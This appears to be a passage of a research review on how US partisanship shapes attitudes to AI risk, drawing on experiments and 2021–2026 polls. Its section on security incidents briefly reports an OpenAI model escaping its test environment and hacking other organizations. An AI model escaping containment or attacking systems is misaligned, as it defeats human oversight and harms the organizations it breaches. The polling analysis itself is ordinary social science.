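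In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) recruited 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents. They told some about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, others about the same uses by Republican candidates, and a control group nothing. Among other things, they asked participants whether they agreed that powerful AI systems "should be stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". In the control group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats agreed. Reading about the deception increased Democrats' support for a ban, whichever party was responsible.

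Partisans also recognized that their own party had broken the rules, but they did not like the party any less. So allegiance protected the party but did not stop Democrats from drawing a conclusion about AI. However, a party's use of AI to deceive voters is not a party cue, because it does not tell supporters what to think about AI.

Polls sometimes include a party cue without testing its effect. The advocacy group Demand Progress (2025) told 747 Democrats that a bill to block state AI laws came mainly from Donald Trump and some Republicans, and about 70% wanted Democratic leaders to oppose it. Many would presumably have opposed it anyway, but measuring how many would require asking a randomly assigned group the same question without the names. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment that varies whether governments or private companies write the rules for AI, but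 not which party supports them. No published trial seems to have varied party support for AI regulation.

### Reminding people who they are

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), a trial registered in August 2026, instead varies which identity people have in mind. Wang plans to ask 600 to 800 people what they expect from AI, then have a random third reflect on their economic group, another third on their cultural group, and the rest on neither. Everyone will then divide $100 among four organizations that address different economic and social problems, and answer questions about policies on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination.

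People state their expectations before they see the reminder, so if the groups then divide the money differently, the reminder has changed what they want done, not what they think AI will do. The earlier surveys could not separate these two effects. However, the trial does not involve political parties, and its outcomes do not include catastrophic risk.

The study is also small for its purpose. With 600 people, it can reliably detect a difference in how two identity groups respond only if that difference is at least about 0.56 standard deviations, or about 0.49 with 800 people. Three weeks of genetics lessons moved attitudes to genetically modified food by only 0.41 standard deviations, so a null result here would be little evidence that the groups respond alike. Data collection was due to end on November 1, but the registry entry, last updated on September 6, contains no results.

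### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines arguments about catastrophic risk, party cues, a test of what people learned and a follow-up months later. In the simplest version of such a study, half the participants would read the argument about wrong goals and shutdown, and half would read something unrelated. Within each half, some would be told that leading figures in their own party take the danger seriously, and the others that leading figures in their party dismiss it. A quiz would then check whether people could state the argument, even if they disagreed with it.

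If the deficit model is right, the argument should raise concern by about the same amount under either cue, mainly among people who pass the quiz. If Kahan is right and views on the issue have become a sign of group membership, people whose leaders dismiss the danger should pass the quiz as often as others do but stay unconcerned. Researchers would also need to ask people how much they trust their party's judgment on technology, to distinguish those who follow a cue out of trust from those who follow it out of loyalty.

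Researchers could use real statements as party cues for Republicans. Senator Josh Hawley attacks AI, while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wants "a lot of red tape out of the way". But researchers would need statements that deal directly with catastrophe. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) describes a similar experiment, which used a novel vaccine to test whether partisan differences come from how people process information or from political leaders' cues.

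The main obstacle is sample size. Researchers would need about 12,500 people in the final survey to reliably detect that the argument works 0.1 standard deviations better under one cue than under the other, or about 3,100 to detect a difference of 0.2. Battiston's team had about a quarter of its original sample in the follow-up. At that rate, a study designed to detect the 0.2 difference would have to start with about 12,000 people, slightly more than that team recruited.

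## Party and AI risk, 2018 to 2026

In 2021, Republicans were about 15 percentage points more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI. By September 2026, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to call its risks very serious. No published trial has varied which party participants are told supports AI regulation, so this reversal is the best available evidence on whether AI risk is becoming a sign of group membership.

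### Values before parties

Party was only weakly related to people's views of AI in 2018. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports that Democrats in Zhang and Dafoe's survey that year were more supportive of developing AI, but that party was not significantly related to whether people thought governing AI was important.

Cultural values predicted attitudes toward AI better than party did. In spring 2021, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults for *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022). They measured individualism and egalitarianism with questions adapted from Kahan's worldview scales, along with general risk aversion and skepticism of new technology. All four traits strongly predicted attitudes toward AI in a model that also included political orientation, age, education and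 income. As with nanotechnology, people's values seem to have shaped their opinions before the parties took clear positions.

Part of this result is almost automatic, because one statement on the skepticism scale was "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", and anyone who agrees with that will probably be wary of AI. The survey also included questions on whether AI should be used, "carefully managed" and regulated by the government, but none about catastrophe.

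A group of 425 students finishing a graduate course in AI, most of whom worked in technical jobs, took the same survey as the public. The students supported using AI more than the public did, by 1.17 points on a five-point scale, but the two groups supported government regulation about equally. Perhaps technical knowledge makes people more comfortable with AI without changing their views on regulation. But the students were also less individualistic, more egalitarian and less skeptical of technology, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of knowledge from those of values.

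### How the Republican lead disappeared

Pew Research Center has asked Americans for years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The table shows the share who said they were more concerned. The figures by party come mainly from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). The Republican figure for 2021 is an estimate based on the 15-point gap that Tech Brew (2025) reports.

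| Year | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 46% | 31% | 37% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | 52% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% |

Between 2021 and 2023, concern rose by about the same amount in both parties, as it would if everyone were reacting to the same news. After 2023, Republican concern fell by nine points and Democratic concern rose by five, while the national figure hardly changed.

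*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) puts the national figure at 52% in June 2026. It does not break the figure down by party, so the parties could have moved apart again without the total showing it.

### Gaps of every size

Other pollsters did publish results by party in 2026, with gaps ranging from 5 points to about 25. The widest gaps are in two September polls, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and the AP-NORC survey that Ortutay and Sanders (2026) describe in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed figures, from surveys of about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July.

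In *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found almost no gap between the parties. They asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society, on a five-point scale starting at "not at all".

| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | Ortutay and Sanders, September 2026 | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |
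| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI will be bad for the environment | Same | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| AI will be bad for jobs | Same | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Opposes new data centers nearby | Same | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| AI will be bad for children's safety online | Same | 66% | 57% | 9 |
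| AI will be bad for the United States overall | Same | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| AI is risky for society (top two answers) | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | Same | 85% | 84% | 1 |

The survey question closest to catastrophic risk shows a wide gap by ideology rather than party. In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. In 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Nearly all of the 17-point gap opened because liberals became more worried.

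### Why some polls find no gap

A question that almost everyone answers "yes" can understate a real difference between the parties. If concern follows a bell curve in each party, YouGov's figures of 53% for Democrats and 29% for Republicans imply that the average Democrat is about 0.63 standard deviations more concerned than the average Republican. With the same difference in concern, if 95% of Democrats answered "yes" to an easier question, 85% of Republicans would too, and the gap would shrink from 24 points to 10 without any change in what people believe.

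The Wisconsin gap, however, was just as small when the team counted only the top two answers, which about half of each party chose, so a low threshold does not explain the result.

The date is a better explanation. The Wisconsin team interviewed people in October 2025, four months after Pew found the parties level, and the wide gaps all come from 2026. The parties did differ somewhat in 2025. In EPIC's 2025 survey, *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, Democrats were nine points more likely than Republicans to say that AI would do more to hurt than help the environment, and six points more likely to say this about the economy. Annenberg's gaps in 2026 were 21 points for the environment and 15 for the economy. This suggests that the gap widened, but the questions were worded differently, so the comparison is only a rough measure of how much.

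Democrats and Republicans may have diverged during 2026 on whether AI is advancing too quickly. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said it was. In July, YouGov's figures were 68% and 56%, and in September an AP-NORC poll found a gap of about 25 points. These figures may not show a steady trend, because a typical poll has only a few hundred supporters of each party and the last figure comes from a different pollster.

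Even in mid-2026, the parties differed by only five points on AI's overall effect on the country, compared with 22 on regulation. Greater pessimism about AI is not the main reason Democrats are more likely to want more regulation. In the February and March survey, the gap on regulation was 24 points. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 83% of people who expected a very negative impact said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive one. But the parties had such similar expectations that the difference in expectations alone would have produced a gap on regulation of only two or three points.

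Mentioning the possible drawbacks of caution in a poll question can also reduce support for it. When Fox News asked voters in late 2025 to choose between careful development of AI and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten chose careful development. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% of people saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead. Republicans who give that answer may be as worried about AI as Democrats are, but more worried about China.

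### What divides politicians

State legislators also agreed more about AI's risks than about what to do about them. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans, and the parties did not differ significantly on whether to start regulating now. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans.

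Jacobson and colleagues also followed the debates over AI laws in three states. They found that a new issue can become partisan through how people define the problem, what policy they propose, which groups get involved, or which older dispute they connect it to.

In 2019, Idaho's legislature considered a bill about algorithms that assess defendants awaiting trial. It originally required proof that these tools were free of bias, and legislators began arguing about whether racial bias was a real problem. The Republican sponsor then dropped that requirement and talked about transparency instead, and the bill passed unanimously. In 2021, a Colorado bill on AI in insurance pricing set civil rights and consumer groups against insurance companies and passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, a Colorado bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican votes, after six academics had spoken or submitted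 testimony in favor of it.

The same process could explain the pattern in Annenberg's polls. The parties already disagreed about the environment, and the gap between them over AI's effect on it is 21 points. They had no similar history of disagreement about mental health, and the gap over AI's effect on that was only six points in the spring.

Losing control of AI is also not an issue traditionally associated with either party. Most Democrats and most Republicans in the AP-NORC poll said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. A law to do this could still divide them, because it would probably need a strong regulator, and Republican legislators were 31 points less supportive than Democratic legislators of building the government's capacity and expertise in AI.

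This evidence has limits. Only about 2% of the legislators the team contacted took part, and the case studies covered only bills that became law, none of which concerned catastrophic risk.

### The change of president

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, between Pew's second and third readings by party. He has pushed to deregulate the AI industry and opposed slowing it down, because he fears China would gain an advantage. If Republican voters were taking their policy views from him, they should have turned against regulation.

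Most Republican voters have not adopted the president's position on AI regulation. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found in May that only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, while about three-quarters wanted strict rules or broad principles. The share of Republicans who told Annenberg that the government had done too little rose from 53% to 58% between the spring and summer surveys. That rise is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign that voters are moving toward the president.

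Changes in trust fit the change of president much better. The table, based on Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), shows how many people had little or no confidence in the government and in AI companies.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
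| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Each party's trust in the government rose or fell depending on whether its own side was in power. This had probably happened by March 2025, when, according to Anderson and Bishop, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI. More Democrats (54%) trusted the European Union to regulate it, so they had not lost faith in regulation itself.

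A Democrat who distrusts Trump can reasonably conclude that AI has become more dangerous since he took office, even if the technology hasn't changed, because the danger depends partly on who is supposed to control it. This would produce a partisan gap without anyone distorting the evidence to stay in good standing with a group, although party loyalty may be why the person distrusts Trump.

Distrust of whoever governs can't be the whole explanation. Trump was also president in 2018, when Democrats supported AI development more than Republicans did, although perhaps few people connected AI with the government then. Conservatives were also no less worried about AI ending humanity in 2026 than in 2023, under President Biden, but their general concern about AI in daily life had probably fallen, as it did among Republicans.

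Knowledge is an even less likely explanation for the reversal. If people in both parties had learned the same things about AI, their concern should have moved in the same direction. Democrats and Republicans also use AI about equally. In Annenberg's summer survey, 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were heavy users, and about a fifth of each had not used AI in the past month. They may have learned different things from different news sources, but then the important question is why they trust those sources.

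The next Democratic presidency would help test two explanations for the gap between the parties. If the gap comes mostly from distrust of the incumbent, Republicans should become the more worried party again, as they were under Biden. If worry about AI has become part of Democratic identity, Democrats should remain more worried, as they have about climate change when the presidency has changed hands.

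### Companies and their friends

Opinions of AI companies have also split by party. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score in the Axios Harris Poll was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the difference was 12 points, and the gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X had also widened, according to Axios. Democrats may be reacting to the companies' closeness to the president, much as people found ChatGPT less persuasive after reading that it leaned toward the other party.

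Anthropic is an exception, with a gap of only one point. It angered the Trump administration in 2026 by refusing to remove safeguards against using its technology for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Republicans apparently have not warmed to Anthropic, which is consistent with the idea that they warm to AI companies the president embraces. But if party cues were very strong, Republicans should rate Anthropic far lower than Democrats do. Many may not have heard about the dispute.

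Republican goodwill toward the industry may also be fading. The share of Republicans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026 (Gallup). This was the largest drop of any political group, though Republicans remained the most trusting.

### An issue that neither party owns

Voters can hardly follow their party's position on AI if they do not know or care what it is. When NBC News (2026) asked voters in March which party was better at handling AI, 20% said the Republicans and 19% the Democrats. A third said neither was good at it, and 24% said they were about the same. Both parties scored lower on AI than on any other issue surveyed. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster whose firm helped conduct the poll, called the issue "up for grabs".

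A month later, Fox News (2026) reported that 51% of voters preferred the Democrats on AI and 46% the Republicans. Nearly everyone seems to have picked a party, so the question probably led many people to state a preference they did not really have. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Even among committed supporters in the September AP-NORC poll, only about half thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

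Annenberg's spring survey named politicians in its question about AI regulation, asking whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat Trump defeated in 2024, would have done a better job than Trump. Among Democrats, 73% said she would have, compared with 8% of Republicans. This 65-point gap was the narrowest of the eight issues in the survey. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. Most people were presumably giving their opinion of Trump and Harris, and knew little about what either would do about AI.

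The partisan gap on AI therefore appeared before most people had a clear party position to follow. This counts against the simplest version of the identity account, in which supporters learn their party's position and adopt it. Supporters could still have judged AI by the people they associate with it, which takes much less political knowledge.

The 2026 midterm campaigns may have clarified the parties' positions. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centers featured prominently in several major races. But all of these polls took place before the November elections, so they cannot show how the campaigns affected opinion.

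### Does the gap widen with knowledge?

The distinctive prediction of Kahan's theory is a wider gap between parties among people who know more, or a positive *d* in the first section's equation. A party gap by itself does not support the theory. None of the 2026 polls provides the figures needed to check the prediction. Annenberg reports its answers by party and by how much people use AI, but not by both together. The Wisconsin team likewise gives separate figures for party and education. The Clearer Thinking study found no relation between ideology and overall concern, but it dates from October 2025, before the wide gaps appeared.

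Annenberg could calculate the combined figures from its existing data, because it asked people how much they had heard about AI and its summer sample included 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans. But if researchers split each party in half by how much people had heard, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points between the party gaps in the two halves. The overall gap on regulation is 22 points, so a detectable difference would require a gap of something like 12 points in one half and 32 in the other. For comparison, Kahan's climate gap grew by only about a fifth between people with low and high test scores. How much people have heard about AI is also a poor measure of how well they understand it.

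In the summer, 81% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. A poll that doesn't account for party could therefore show that informed people worry more, even if the information had changed nobody's mind.

A quiz on the arguments for AI risk, given to several thousand people, would be a better test. Researchers should ask separately about the chance of catastrophe and about regulation, because people who understand politics will know that Democrats usually favor regulation. If the gap between the parties widened only on regulation, the reason might just be that these people know where the parties stand.

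### The security incidents

Developments in AI also gave people new reasons to worry in 2026. During the summer, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other organizations, and in September the leaders of several AI companies called for a slowdown. If the danger had seemed theoretical until then, concern should have jumped in both parties.

General concern about AI did not rise sharply. In September, after the warnings about rogue AI agents, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that almost the same share of people as in March expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The share who thought AI was moving too fast also shows no rise, at 71% in a YouGov poll in early May, 63% in July, and 64% in the AP-NORC poll in September.

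These may be the wrong questions, since an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers has little effect on most people's daily lives. Quinnipiac's finding that 73% were concerned about human survival is more relevant, but there is no earlier figure to compare it with. In a September headline, YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly". Liberals' concern about human extinction rose by 19 points, but that rise is measured from 2023, so some or all of it could have come before the incidents.

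If the incidents did raise concern about extinction, something must have offset the effect among conservatives, whose figure fell by a point. Trump's reassurances may have done so. The incidents may also have persuaded mainly people who already distrusted the companies. To find out, researchers would need answers to the same question from just before and just after the events, broken down by party. Annenberg is well placed to do this because 93% of the people in its spring survey answered again in the summer. A third round could show who changed their minds.

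Real-world developments can move both parties in the same direction, as data centers have. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to building them nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Supporters of either party can see a data center and read their electricity bill. Opposing a data center is very different from fearing extinction, but this is a clear case of concern about AI rising quickly without the parties moving apart.

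### Gender, age and religion

Women are somewhat more worried about AI than men. In a 2026 Pew survey described by The Washington Stand, 68% of women and 58% of men said AI was moving too fast. In the Wisconsin survey, 51% of women and 45% of men put AI's risk to society in the top two categories, a wider gap than between Democrats and Republicans.

The age gap in concern about AI has reversed, much as the party gap has. In 2023, 42% of adults under 30 and 59% of those aged 50 to 64 were more concerned than excited about AI, McClain and Park report. In June 2026 the figures were 55% and 47%. Younger voters lean Democratic, so the two reversals may partly be the same change. Young adults also have their own reasons to worry. The share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

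There is less evidence about religion. Religious people might object to AI on moral grounds whatever its risks, as some opponents of genetically modified food do. About 27% of people in the Wisconsin survey agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits, roughly half the share who gave absolute answers about genetic engineering. The report does not break these answers down by religion. Robert Maginnis, a senior fellow at the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group, told its site The Washington Stand that AI promised "tremendous benefits" but raised questions about human autonomy and relationships. A Republican with those concerns has reasons to be wary of AI regardless of the president's position.

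### Other countries

Little of the evidence on party comes from outside the United States. The experiment by Battiston and colleagues included Germans and Italians, but it tested how people reacted to politicians with no party, so it does not show whether the left or the right was more worried to begin with.

Only a few years ago, Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about largely the same technology, so American opinion gives no reason to assume that the left is naturally more worried. If trust in the government explains much of the change since then, the side that is out of power may be the more worried one in other countries too.
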